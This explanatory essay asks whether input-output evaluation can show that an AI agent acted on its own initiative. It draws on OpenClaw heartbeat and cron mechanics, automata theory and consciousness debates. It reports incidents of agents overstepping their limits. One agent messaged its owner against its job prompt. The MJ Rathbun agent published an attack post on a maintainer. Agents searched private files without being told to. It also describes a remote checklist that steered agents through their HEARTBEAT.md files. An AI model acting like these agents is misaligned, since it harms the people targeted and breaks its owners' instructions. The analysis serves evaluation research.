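# Can input-output tests show that an AI agent acted on its own initiative?

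## Self-initiated action and the tests that pair inputs with outputs

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out work over many steps, such as sorting a mailbox or fixing software. At first, people mostly gave an agent a task and closed it when the task was done. By 2026, many were leaving their agents running. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) describes users who install an open-source agent such as OpenClaw or Hermes on their own machine, connect it to their email and calendar, and let it work on its own. An agent left running sometimes does something nobody asked for, and it can be hard to tell whether the action began with the agent or with something a person set up earlier and forgot. The standard way to test AI systems, giving them an input and scoring the output, does not obviously help distinguish the two.

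At seven minutes past midnight on Sunday 15 March 2026, an OpenClaw agent called Reef wrote to its owner on Telegram: "Sunday morning, Jounes. What's on the agenda?" Jounes hadn't asked for the message and wanted to know where it came from, so a separate AI session searched the logs. Reef's *The Sunday Greeting* (2026) reports the findings (times here are the owner's local time). A small program that runs every sixty seconds had started a research job at 23:33. The job's prompt instructed the agent to write only to files and send no messages. The agent tried to save its findings, but the file already held identical text, so the write failed, and the agent kept retrying. A second job began at 00:04 and failed in the same way. At 00:05:29 a loop detector in OpenClaw issued a warning to stop retrying and report the task as failed. At 00:07:09 the agent tried to open its memory file for 15 March,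 which did not exist yet. Five seconds later a connection to Telegram opened, and the agent sent the greeting instead of a failure report.

This is a self-published account of one incident, so it is useful for thinking through the question but is little more than an illustration. It does, however, include most of the difficulties.

### Model, harness and agent

A language model is a trained network that turns text into more text. *Transforming Agency* (2024) describes the steps for GPT-3, an early and well-documented example. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and the software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until it reaches an end marker or a length limit, and then nothing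 happens until somebody sends more text.

Developers see this when they use a model's API. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as "stateless". The programmer sends the entire conversation with every request, and the earlier "replies" in it need not have come from Claude. A newer option stores the conversation on the server until five minutes after the last request, which saves resending the text but does not start the model running. Szeider's *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (2026) describes early language models as "alive" for only one moment.

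The harness, the software around the model, turns the model into an agent. It calls the model, stores its memory in files and carries out its actions. If the output contains a request to open a file, the harness opens the file, adds the contents to the text and calls the model again. This cycle sometimes continues for days. An agent is the model together with its harness, memory and tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

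Something always has to call the model. Cloudflare's developer guide *Autonomous responses* is about agents that need to "act on their own". In most of its examples, a reminder fires, another program sends a notice or a workflow finishes, and the software then adds a message to the conversation and triggers the model. A common arrangement of this kind is a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals to check whether anything needs doing. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that most public language models lack spontaneous action because engineers built them to answer requests, and that such action is possible in principle. That may well be right. But if "self-initiated" meant "without any trigger", the answer would always be no for the systems people actually run, and Jounes would learn nothing from it.

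### One ordinary test item

Input-output evaluation judges a system only by what goes in and what comes out. Anthropic's guide contains an example. The question asks for the Latin for "ant" and offers (A) Apoidea, (B) Rhopalocera and (C) Formicidae. The programmer writes the start of the model's answer, up to the opening bracket, and limits the output to a single token. The model outputs "C". With an answer key, this becomes a benchmark item, and the model gets one point for matching the key. (Formicidae is actually the zoological family and the Latin word is *formica*, but the key would still list C.) A benchmark is a large collection of such items, and the score is usually the share that the model gets right. Sometimes the model does not write an answer. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) explains that on MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam for language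 models, a common method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the candidate letters.

The evaluator chooses when the model runs, what the question is and when the answer is over. This suits a test of Latin but is a problem for a test of initiative, because the evaluator has already decided the things the test was meant to find out.

Tests for agents are much richer than this, but they mostly still pair an input with an output. Anthropic describes tests in which an agent works through many turns with real tools and a grader checks the state of the world at the end, such as whether a flight reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. El Filali and Bedar go further and hold that a single correct output proves nothing about an agent, so evaluators have to look at behaviour over time and under changing conditions. Even then, somebody assigns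 the task and somebody decides that the run has ended. If Reef's research job had been a test item, a grader would have checked the research file and ignored the greeting.

### Moment, content and goal

"Did the agent start it?" combines three questions that can have different answers: what determined when the agent acted, what determined what it did, and where its goal came from.

According to the logs, a timer started the job, a failing write delayed it, and the greeting came 105 seconds after the loop warning. No person chose that moment, but it is hard to say that the agent chose it either. Reef's write-up stresses that no scheduled job produced the message. That is fair about the wording but misleading about the timing, since a scheduled job started the run.

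The case that the agent acted on its own initiative is strongest for the content of the message. Nobody supplied the sentence. The agent looked up the date and wrote a greeting that suited a Sunday, but not quite the hour. It did this even though the prompt for the job had ruled out messages altogether.

The origin of the goal is less clear. According to the write-up, the agent also had a standing instruction to "be genuinely helpful", which outweighed the narrower ban once the task had failed. If so, the goal came from a text that was in place before the job began. But the logs record only times and events, and the write-up's explanation is an inference from their order. A greeting could also simply be a likely output for a model trained on conversations when its task has failed and it can still message the user. Distinguishing these explanations would require removing the instruction and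 rerunning the same situation many times.

A self-initiated action is one whose timing, content or goal is not fixed by an outside request, and anyone who uses the term should say which of these they mean. Reef's greeting was self-initiated in its content but probably not in its goal. Its timing was self-initiated only if one disregards a timer and an error message.

The timing, content and goal of an action can have different sources. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it, and the agent published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the person running the agent then came forward anonymously and called it all a social experiment. Shambaugh's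 own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the operator's statement. The operator had told the agent to set up its own reminders for nearly everything, answer comments and blog often, but denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. On that account, the timing came from Shambaugh's rejection and a schedule the agent had written on instruction, and the content came from the agent. The source of the goal is less clear. The agent's personality file contained the line "Don't stand down" and an invitation for the agent to revise the file, and the operator did not know when that line was added. The goal may therefore have come from the operator or from something the agent wrote some days earlier.

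### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Reef can send a Telegram message, but Jounes wants to know how often it will do so unasked. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that can assign staff to tasks in the most productive way but does it badly because it favours one gender or age group.

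Capabilities and propensities also call for different mathematics. In the standard model of a capability, the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is the steepness of the curve, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the probability of success. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one to get A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)). Success is likely only when the propensity θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and A scales the peak to 1. One of their test items offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth the most on average, but a system that is too reckless or too timid will not choose it. Initiative plausibly follows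 the same pattern, since an assistant that never speaks up will let a deadline pass, and users will soon mute one that speaks up every ten minutes.

It is less clear that existing propensity tests can measure initiative. The battery by Romero and colleagues covers 28 propensities, and the closest to initiative are intrinsic motivation and self-direction. Every item is a forced choice among three options, so it can show which option a model picks when it has to pick one, but not whether the model would have acted without being asked. Testing that requires a setup in which the model could really do nothing.

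### Why it matters who started it

Safety tests are limited because evaluators write them for situations they have thought of. In October 2026, NDTV's *I Love You* relayed a user's account of two OpenClaw agents on one laptop whose owner had been ill and went to bed without telling them. Over six hours, the agents sent more than 60 messages, searched the laptop for the owner's address and looked for ways to contact the emergency services. By this account, the agents went through private files without being told to, and a test that begins with a request would not have revealed this. Romero and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Code of Practice already suggests taking propensities into account.

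It can also be unclear who is responsible for the harm, and the parties sometimes disagree about whether anyone requested the action. In January 2026 a user of Google's Gemini complained that it had texted a colleague at dawn without consent. Google replied that the user may have answered "yes" when Gemini offered to send the message, according to The Korea Herald's *AI sent message without consent?* Shambaugh puts the odds that MJ Rathbun acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed the attack at 20%, and that a human wrote it all at 5%. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes that when an agent acts under somebody's mandate, that person is responsible for its behaviour, and when nobody holds a mandate, whoever owns the agent and can shut it down is responsible. Under this rule the operator is responsible whether or not they directed the attack, though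 ordering an attack and failing to supervise an agent are different offences. Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of autonomy matters less than people suppose, because personalized harassment has become easy in all three scenarios.

Finally, people draw large conclusions from small incidents. After an AI assistant called Henry got itself a phone number overnight and rang its owner, the entrepreneur Alex Finn, Finn asked whether this was artificial general intelligence. NDTV's *Won't Stop Calling* quotes a commenter who answered that the call was automation with permissions and persistence, and that the agency was "still entirely human-defined".

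### Two views of what would count as evidence

One view is that watching a system's behaviour for long enough provides all the evidence needed to judge whether it has agency. Ferreira holds that nobody observes agency directly, in machines or otherwise. People infer it from patterns over time: what a system responds to and when, which goals it puts first, and whether it changes course after a failure. Most current agents wait for a request, an event or a schedule, so the behaviour to watch is how they handle the question of whether and when to act, which Ferreira calls the activation problem. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) take a related but more cautious view. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that one may treat a system as having beliefs and goals where this accounts for what it does. They ask when a system, even a thermostat,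 behaves as if it were an agent, and leave open whether a "true" agent needs anything more. Relying on behaviour is attractive because people already judge one another this way, and because it doesn't require a finished theory of what goes on inside.

The opposing view is that initiative depends on how a system is organized inside, so behaviour alone cannot establish it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that definitions based on behaviour risk confusing mimicry with agency. This is a concern for models trained on vast amounts of text by people who do take initiative. Szeider had agents working on an impossible task rate its unpleasantness on a seven-point scale. Their ratings fell by 1.17 points after they used a tool that claimed to restore their equilibrium but did nothing. The agents may merely have produced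 fitting text, or the tool's message may have changed something inside them that they reported correctly. Szeider concludes that behavioural data alone cannot distinguish the two. The most demanding version of this view comes from enactivism, which holds that a mind is the activity of a self-maintaining being. *Transforming Agency* requires that an agent keep itself in existence as a distinct individual, that its norms arise from what it needs to continue existing, and that it be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets these requirements, but on this account a language model does not, however long it runs and whatever it outputs. Memory, tools and a loop that feeds its output back to it do, however, bring it somewhat closer to being a source of what it does.

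## Deciding where the agent ends and what woke it

Before running any test, an evaluator has to decide which parts of the system count as the agent and list everything that can wake it. These two steps determine much of the answer in advance. OpenClaw is a convenient example because Reef and MJ Rathbun both ran on it and its developers publish enough documentation to follow a single wake-up from start to finish.

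### How OpenClaw wakes an agent

The gateway, a program that runs all the time on the owner's computer or on a server, is at the centre of OpenClaw's harness. It connects the model to chat apps and tools, and it keeps the schedule.

With every call, the gateway sends the model several text files along with the conversation. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. AGENTS.md contains operating instructions, SOUL.md the agent's persona, USER.md facts about the owner, and MEMORY.md the long-term memory, which the gateway includes only in private chats. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions.

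The heartbeat timer fires every 30 minutes by default. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, in versions up to summer 2026 the gateway then sends the model a fixed prompt as a user message. The prompt tells the model to follow the short checklist in HEARTBEAT.md strictly and not to revive old tasks from earlier conversations. An entry might be a quick check for urgent email. If there is nothing to report, the model answers HEARTBEAT_OK and the gateway discards the answer. If the file exists but is empty, the gateway skips the run without calling the model. If the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do. Deleting the file therefore gives the agent much more room to act than emptying it, though owners who do either probably intend the same thing.

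Cron jobs run tasks at exact times, such as a briefing at seven every morning or a reminder in 20 minutes. They can run in a fresh session, without the earlier conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, cron runs "inside the Gateway process (not inside the model)". Other programs can wake the agent through a web address, and new Gmail messages can wake it too. OpenClaw's *Automation* describes an optional feature called inferred commitments. If a user mentions an upcoming interview, for example, the software can plan a check-in afterwards that the user never requested.

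OpenClaw's chat history hides heartbeat prompts and HEARTBEAT_OK replies from the owner. Its ledger of background tasks records every cron job but no heartbeats, so an auditor who checks only the ledger may find a message with no apparent cause. Listing all the triggers requires the configuration and the full transcript.

The evaluator also needs the version number. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md when it runs and now manages heartbeats as scheduled jobs, or "automations". Under the current arrangement, described in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a new installation gets one job called "Proactive check", which still runs every 30 minutes by default. A private notepad replaces the checklist, and NO_REPLY replaces HEARTBEAT_OK. One command lists all the jobs, including disabled ones. That list is a sensible place to start, but it is incomplete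 because a finished background command or a restart can also start a run.

The developers also changed how much initiative they encourage. Their earlier documentation called the heartbeat prompt "intentionally broad" and described occasional "anything you need?" messages as part of its purpose. A later edition of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* calls the prompt "intentionally narrow" and leaves such check-ins for the owner to set up. The same message could therefore be documented behavior in the earlier version but unexpected in the later one. The later edition also describes transcript markers that help an evaluator distinguish a heartbeat from a cron job or a finished command.

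### One wake-up, two boundaries

Suppose the timer fires at 14:30. The model reads the checklist, finds an email about a cancelled flight and messages the owner. Did something outside the agent wake it?

If the agent is just the model, then something outside the agent woke it, because the model was replying to a message from the gateway. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* that the model processes a heartbeat as just another user message. Hermes works similarly. Its heartbeat prompt "fires as a normal user turn" once the session is idle and the interval has passed (Nous Research, *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*). Under this definition, even the agent's own memory file is an outside input.

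If the agent is the model together with its harness, memory and tools, then nothing outside the agent started the run. The timer is part of the agent, so its firing is an internal event. The email came from outside, but it didn't start the run.

Both descriptions are correct, but the owner learns little from either. Wherever the evaluator draws the agent's boundary, OpenClaw's developers chose the 30-minute setting, and the owner kept it. Similarly, an alarm clock rings because of its own mechanism, at an hour someone else chose. The evaluator should record separately whether a trigger lies inside the agent and who chose it.

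The right boundary depends on the purpose. Someone comparing two models should draw it around the model and keep the harness and files identical, so that any difference comes from the models. Someone like Jounes, who wants to know what his installed agent did, should include the harness and memory. But this wider boundary also puts the owner's words inside the agent, so if the owner once wrote "check in with me during the day" in HEARTBEAT.md, a check-in can look like the agent's own idea. An evaluator who uses the wider boundary therefore has to find out who wrote each instruction and set each timer.

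It also helps to decide where the agent ends before reading the logs. Otherwise a company can count the timer as part of the agent when advertising a proactive assistant, then call it a setting the customer left on when facing a complaint. Enactivists hold that a living thing draws its own boundary by maintaining itself, but the evaluator has to choose the boundary of a software agent.

### When the agent writes its own schedule

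The harder case is an agent that adds a line to its own checklist or creates a cron job, and wakes hours later because of it. The timer is then part of the agent, and the agent set it. MJ Rathbun's reminders worked this way, although the operator had told the agent to create them.

*Agents of Chaos* offers some evidence on whether agents do this without being told. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents fail. Two of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Each had a virtual machine that ran around the clock, access to email and the chat service Discord, and permission to change any file in its workspace. An agent trying to set up an email account, for example, could have put the remaining steps in HEARTBEAT.md or a cron job and worked through them between conversations. Shapira and colleagues were surprised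 that the agents rarely or never did so. The agents kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, and one of them, Ash, did so even after being told to act autonomously.

Shapira and colleagues accept that technical faults may explain part of the result. Heartbeats and cron jobs often failed to fire, and some agents, including Ash, had no working cron jobs for the first few days. On 10 February, during the study, the team installed a newer version of OpenClaw that fixed some of the faults. After the upgrade, they still saw no agent organize its work this way without explicit instructions.

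The study focused on security failures, and its remark about scheduling is a general observation rather than a measured rate. People also messaged the agents throughout, so the agents may have had few long stretches in which to continue working alone. OpenClaw's default prompt may have mattered too, because it includes an instruction not to infer old tasks from prior chats. A model that obeys it will not return to an email account it left half-finished the day before. The result is good evidence that a working timer and permission to edit files don't by themselves produce an agent that sets its own agenda. It is weaker evidence about what these models would do under a more encouraging prompt, and it provides little evidence about later models.

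Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, added a routine to their own checklists because Moltbook's instructions told them to. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, from 27 January to 9 March 2026, and examined the instructions behind them. An OpenClaw agent connects to Moltbook through a skill, a text file describing something the agent can do. The skill instructs the agent to add an entry to its checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, to fetch and follow another file from Moltbook's server if 30 minutes have passed since the last check. The agent then downloads that file every half hour and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment or a post.

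The agent wrote the entry in HEARTBEAT.md by copying an instruction, so the file's edit history, which would show that the agent wrote it, could be mistaken for evidence of initiative. The entry is inside the agent, but the checklist it points to is outside, on a server where Moltbook can change it at any time. Using 41 archived snapshots, Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to Moltbook's instructions during the 40 days. Rate limits and content filters altered the agents' behaviour immediately. Agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became an explicit step in the checklist. A redesign of the remote checklist halved the number of posts per day after 1 March.

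These are before-and-after comparisons on a live site, with no group of agents that kept the old instructions, so other events could explain part of any one shift. But posting fell by half after the checklist changed, which suggests that the checklist, rather than the agents, largely determined how often they posted. The checklist did not supply the words of each post. The overall pattern also doesn't show where any particular post came from, because an owner can tell an agent what to write. The spacing of an account's posts is one clue to whether that happened.

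Newer harnesses give the model more control over when it runs. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes recurring jobs in which the agent can propose when its next check should happen. The operator can set limits, such as a minimum of 15 minutes and a maximum of four hours, and the gateway silently adjusts any proposal outside them. If the agent wakes after exactly four hours, an evaluator can't tell from the wake-up time alone whether it asked for four hours or two days. The evaluator needs a record of both the proposal and the actual wake-up time.

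*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a similar tool. The model specifies how many seconds to wait and which prompt it should receive on waking. However, the user has to start the loop, and the instructions require the model to pass the user's prompt back unchanged each time, so the model chooses when to resume work on a goal the user set.

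Other designs give the agent more control over when it wakes. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents on weeks of replayed events and compares three ways of waking them: a sleep command, a watcher that filters incoming news, and a list of timers that the agent manages itself. All three let the agent schedule a wake-up for any moment and attach a note to each timer explaining its purpose. The note is useful evidence about the goal because it was written before the action, although it is still only text that the model produced. In *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents search for better solutions to mathematical and engineering problems and can create their own heartbeat events, triggered by the time, the number of attempts or a change in score. One built-in heartbeat prompts an agent to reconsider its approach when it has stopped improving. The agent's own results therefore help determine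 when this heartbeat goes off, under a rule that the designers wrote.

*A Life of Its Own* (2026) examines the code of companion agents and related projects. Letta Code lets an agent store prompts for its own later turns. In another project, pulse, the heartbeat prompt lets the model choose between exploration, creation, outreach and rest. The user can also switch on a quiet mode in pulse, which the paper distinguishes from the model choosing not to act. Either could lead to a night without messages, but only the model's choice would be evidence about the agent.

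### Classifying the entries in a log

Every action can eventually be traced back to something people supplied, if only the training data. A more useful rule is to look for the earliest text or setting that already specifies the feature being examined, such as the action's timing. Moltbook's skill file is the earliest source for the timing of the half-hourly visits to Moltbook, so the agent gets no credit for it. If an operator tells an agent to set reminders but leaves the times open, the agent does get credit for the times. The table applies this rule to five common log entries.

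| Log entry | What fixed the moment? | What fixed the content? | Where did the goal come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message from the user | The user | The request, with details left to the model | The user |
| Heartbeat with tasks on the checklist | A timer set by the developers or owner | The checklist, with details left to the model | Whoever first specified the task |
| Heartbeat with an empty checklist | The same timer | The model, if the harness calls it at all | Unclear: memory, standing instructions or training |
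| Timer the agent set | The agent, unless an instruction gave the time | The prompt the agent stored, and the model's response to it | The task or instruction that led the agent to set it, if there was one |
| Incoming web text | Whatever made the agent fetch it, or an alert that delivered it | The text and the model together | The text's author if the agent adopted a request in it, otherwise the existing task |

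The heartbeat with an empty checklist leaves the agent the most to decide, so it is the most interesting case for a test of initiative. It also requires checking the harness, because in older versions of OpenClaw a heartbeat with an empty checklist never reached the model. If the agent acted anyway, something else had woken it.

Incoming text is the easiest source to lose track of. In OpenClaw, heartbeats run by default in the same session as the owner's conversation, so whatever the agent reads in the background can influence what it does later. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an email that recommends a particular version of some software. The owner never opens the email, but the agent reads it during a heartbeat and saves the recommendation to memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to install the software, and the agent picks that version. That day's log shows the owner's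 request and a version the owner didn't specify, so the choice looks like the agent's own judgement. If the memory file doesn't record where the recommendation came from, the evaluator has to search the earlier heartbeats for the email.

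## What a record of inputs and outputs can settle in principle

The multiple-choice question about ants gives the model no opportunity to start anything. But automata theory, the mathematics of abstract machines, shows that a test based on inputs and outputs could in principle detect an agent acting on its own initiative.

### A machine with internal state

Divide time into ticks. At each tick t the machine is in a state s(t), receives an input u(t), produces an output o(t) and moves to its next state. Two rules describe it completely:

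s(t + 1) = F(s(t), u(t))

o(t) = G(s(t), u(t))

The state is everything about the machine's past that can still affect what it does. For an OpenClaw agent, that includes the conversation so far, the memory files and the list of scheduled jobs. The trained network is part of the rules F and G, since it doesn't change from one tick to the next.

"No input" counts as one of the possible inputs. Suppose an afternoon's log shows four half-hour ticks without input. The agent does nothing on the first three, and on the fourth it asks its owner, "Did you ever hear back from the landlord?" The output differed across identical inputs, so no fixed rule from present input to output can explain the record. Assuming the log is complete, either the agent's state changed or chance played a part.

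Chance is a plausible explanation for an unprompted message, because the software around a language model usually picks tokens at random. A machine with no memory could send a message with probability p on each silent tick. Its first message would then come on the kth tick with probability p(1 − p)^(k − 1), and a long silence would not make a message more likely on the next tick. If the messages cluster three hours after the owner stops typing, a memoryless machine is a poor explanation, and the agent is probably keeping track of something.

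A one-shot test can't produce a record like this because it stops after one answer, so a silent tick never occurs. An evaluator who leaves the machine running and logs the silences can see much more while still pairing inputs with outputs. The definition also covers feedback, where the agent's outputs change its later inputs.

If the agent is taken to be the model alone, it has no silent ticks, because even a heartbeat prompt is an input. If the agent includes the harness, a heartbeat that delivers no news is a silent tick, and a complete record can show that no outside event immediately preceded the action. The record can also show whether any earlier input contained the words of the message or requested it. Identifying the agent's goal is harder, because the record contains only behaviour, and several goals may fit the same behaviour.

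### No finite test rules out every other machine

In 1956 the mathematician Edward F. Moore proved a limit on all experiments that observe only a machine's inputs and outputs. For any machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines would have given the same results, even though some further experiment would distinguish them from the first. This holds even if the experimenter chooses each input after seeing the previous output. If the experiment lasted N ticks, a second machine could copy the first for N ticks, counting as it goes, and do something different on tick N + 1.

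For an agent, the second machine could be a counter that sends a message after 10,000 silent ticks. With half-hour ticks, it stays quiet for about 208 days. An evaluator who watches it for six months will see an agent that never acts unless asked.

An evaluator who knows that the machine has at most n states can learn more from testing it. Moore showed that a finite experiment can then identify the machine's behaviour completely, provided the machine can get from any state to any other. Otherwise, an early input could make some states permanently unreachable. A deterministic machine that receives no input must return to an earlier state within n ticks, and from then on it repeats itself. If it produces no output during n ticks without input, it will therefore produce none until it receives input.

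But n grows very quickly with memory. A counter needs only 14 bits to reach 10,000, but 14 bits allow 16,384 states, so the evaluator would have to wait 341 days to be sure. Each extra bit doubles the wait. A one-kilobyte memory file allows 2^8192 states, and a real agent has many such files, so the cap, though useful for a thermostat, is almost useless for an OpenClaw agent.

An evaluator can shorten the test by simulating every clock the agent reads. If each tick takes ten seconds to run, 10,000 ticks take about 28 hours. Reading the list of scheduled jobs is quicker, although that is no longer a black-box test. An agent that has set itself a reminder for next July behaves just like the counter, but the list shows the reminder.

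### Inputs that nobody logged

The reasoning so far assumes that the log contains every input. Suppose an agent writes to its owner at nine every morning, and the log shows nothing before the message. The agent may contain a counter that restarts after 48 half-hour ticks, or a program on somebody else's server may contact the agent at nine through a channel that the log omits. Both explanations predict the same record, and another year of logging would add 365 more messages that fit both. More generally, an evaluator who can explain a pattern by an internal state can also explain it by a hidden input that carries the same information.

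It helps to disturb one clock but not the other, for example by freezing the agent's computer from midnight until three. An agent that counts its own ticks will then write at noon, while an agent that responds to the outside server will still write at nine. Because the evaluator imposes the freeze from outside, it is just one more input, and the test is still an input-output experiment.

The result is harder to interpret with real software, because most programs read the computer's clock instead of counting ticks, and computers usually correct their clocks over the internet. An agent that had set its own daily job would therefore also write at nine after the freeze. To tell whether that job or the outside server triggered the message, the evaluator could block incoming connections for a day and see whether the message still arrives.

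Hidden inputs are common in practice. The log may omit heartbeats, a remote checklist or a person's typing. A longer log of MJ Rathbun's posts would do little to settle whether a human wrote them, but a log of the operator's access to the machine might. The claim that nothing outside the agent prompted an action is reliable only to the extent that the evaluator has identified every input channel.

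### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

Two machines can respond identically to every possible series of inputs and still work differently inside. The best-known argument based on this fact is about consciousness. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) criticizes theories on which consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, mainly integrated information theory (IIT). As the paper describes IIT, a network with feedback loops is conscious to some degree, while a feedforward network, in which signals travel only one way, never is.

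But any network with loops has a feedforward counterpart with the same input-output function. For a limited time, an engineer can build one by making a copy of the network for each time step and passing the results from copy to copy. Doerig and colleagues call this unfolding, and conclude that no behavioural experiment can distinguish the two networks, so a theory on which only one of them is conscious is either false or untestable. For machines with finitely many states, *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) points to a technique from algebra that also makes the match exact.

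Supporters of IIT accept the mathematics. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small coin-counting machines that each output a 1 after receiving eight 1s, ignoring any 0s in between. The machines are wired differently and the theory treats them differently, but they all produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

A second example is closer to the problem of initiative. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) describes a machine with two internal on/off variables, x and y, whose output is x. A rival machine has no such variables and instead uses a table that lists the right output for every possible history of inputs up to some length. The table gets large quickly. With one on/off input every half hour, a single day has about 280 trillion possible histories. But within the chosen length, no input-output test can distinguish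 the two machines.

Suppose both machines send a message on a silent tick, the first because y switched on an hour earlier and the second because its table lists a message for that history. For both machines, the record correctly shows that no outside event set off the message at that moment. But it can't show whether something like a stored intention caused the message, because the record is the same for both machines and only the first contains anything of that kind.

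The unfolding argument matters less for agents than for consciousness. One of its premises is that only measurements of their internal workings can physically distinguish two systems with the same input-output function. Doerig and colleagues use another premise to rule out relying on those measurements in consciousness research. They argue that researchers can't treat brain activity as an indicator of consciousness from the start, because how the brain produces consciousness is what the research is trying to find out. But an evaluator who wants to know which file led an agent to send a message is asking an ordinary question about causes, and can open the files, delete one and run the agent again.

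The unfolding argument remains in dispute, but agent evaluations don't depend on the outcome. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), critics have challenged the argument's premises on practical, methodological and philosophical grounds, and some reject its ban on brain measurements. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that integrated information theory (IIT) cuts consciousness off from anything measurable, so that even people's reports of their own experience lose their value as evidence.

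*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* gives a more useful reply. The two machines produce the same outputs from the same inputs, but somebody could tell them apart by setting y directly and watching what follows, because the table machine has no y to set. Doerig and colleagues could answer that a larger table would cover this intervention too, since they count direct stimulation of the brain as another input. But the builder would have to know in advance every place where an evaluator might intervene, and nobody builds agents like that. Measures of how far internal state determines an action rely on interventions of this kind.

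Language-model agents also keep much of their state where people can read it. In the usual design, a single pass through the network is feedforward, and the feedback loop runs through text and files that the harness returns to the network as input. An evaluator can therefore read some of what they would have to infer about a sealed machine.

### Fixed rules and rules that the agent revises

An agent might follow its designers' rule for when to act, or it might revise that rule as it goes. Revising the rule sounds much more like initiative. Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that one prominent set of proposed tests couldn't distinguish the two.

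The tests come from *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026), which proposes machines that learn without engineers managing every step. In such a machine, one component learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a third, System M, decides when to use each. The paper proposes testing System M on how efficiently it switches between ways of learning when conditions change. The whole machine would be compared with people, for example on how many attempts it needs to learn a new video game or how many hours of exposure it needs to acquire a language.

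Kalaitzidis rejects a benchmark if a system without the mechanism in question can pass it. A machine that revises its own rules for switching and one that follows a fixed table might both learn the game in 40 attempts, and both would score 40. The score also wouldn't show whether the machine had decided to switch or somebody outside had made it switch.

The criticism is partly unfair to the proposal, because Dupoux and colleagues say that System M's core policy is "hardwired" and never set out to show that it rewrites itself. Kalaitzidis replies that a machine described as autonomous ought to meet the stronger standard, which is a dispute about the word "autonomous" as much as about the tests. *The Evaluation Trap* is also a conceptual audit with no experiments. Still, the point about scores holds for any benchmark that reports only how well an agent timed its actions.

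Suppose an agent keeps its rule for acting in a file and edits the file. Under the state-machine definition, the current rule is part of the agent's state, and a larger, fixed rule governs how the file changes. Any finite machine that revises its rules can therefore also be described as a machine with fixed rules and more states. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, so the evaluator has to say beforehand which part of the system counts as "the rule". This is often easy with agents. For example, MJ Rathbun's personality file is an obvious candidate, and its edit history would show whether the agent changed it.

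Kalaitzidis suggests two remedies. The first is to interrupt the feedback that the system supposedly learns from and see whether its adaptation suffers. The second is to compare the system with a version whose switching somebody else controls, and to treat a difference in behaviour as evidence that the switching comes from within the system. For a persistent agent, the second test could use a twin whose wake-up times come from a list prepared in advance. If the twins do equally well, the first agent's control over its schedule made no measurable difference. If their results differ, the control matters, but the agent may still be following a fixed rule that happens to work better than the list.

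### How much a quiet period proves

Evaluators often observe a stretch of time in which nothing happens. Surgeons have the same problem when they report an operation with no complications so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind them that after n cases without an event, for n above about 30, the probability of the event could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence.

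If an event has probability π in each case, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − π)^n. Setting that chance equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on the probability of an event that was never observed. The exact limit, which appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, is π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. For events that can happen at any moment at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in a period of length T is e^(−λT), and setting that equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on λ of about 3/T.

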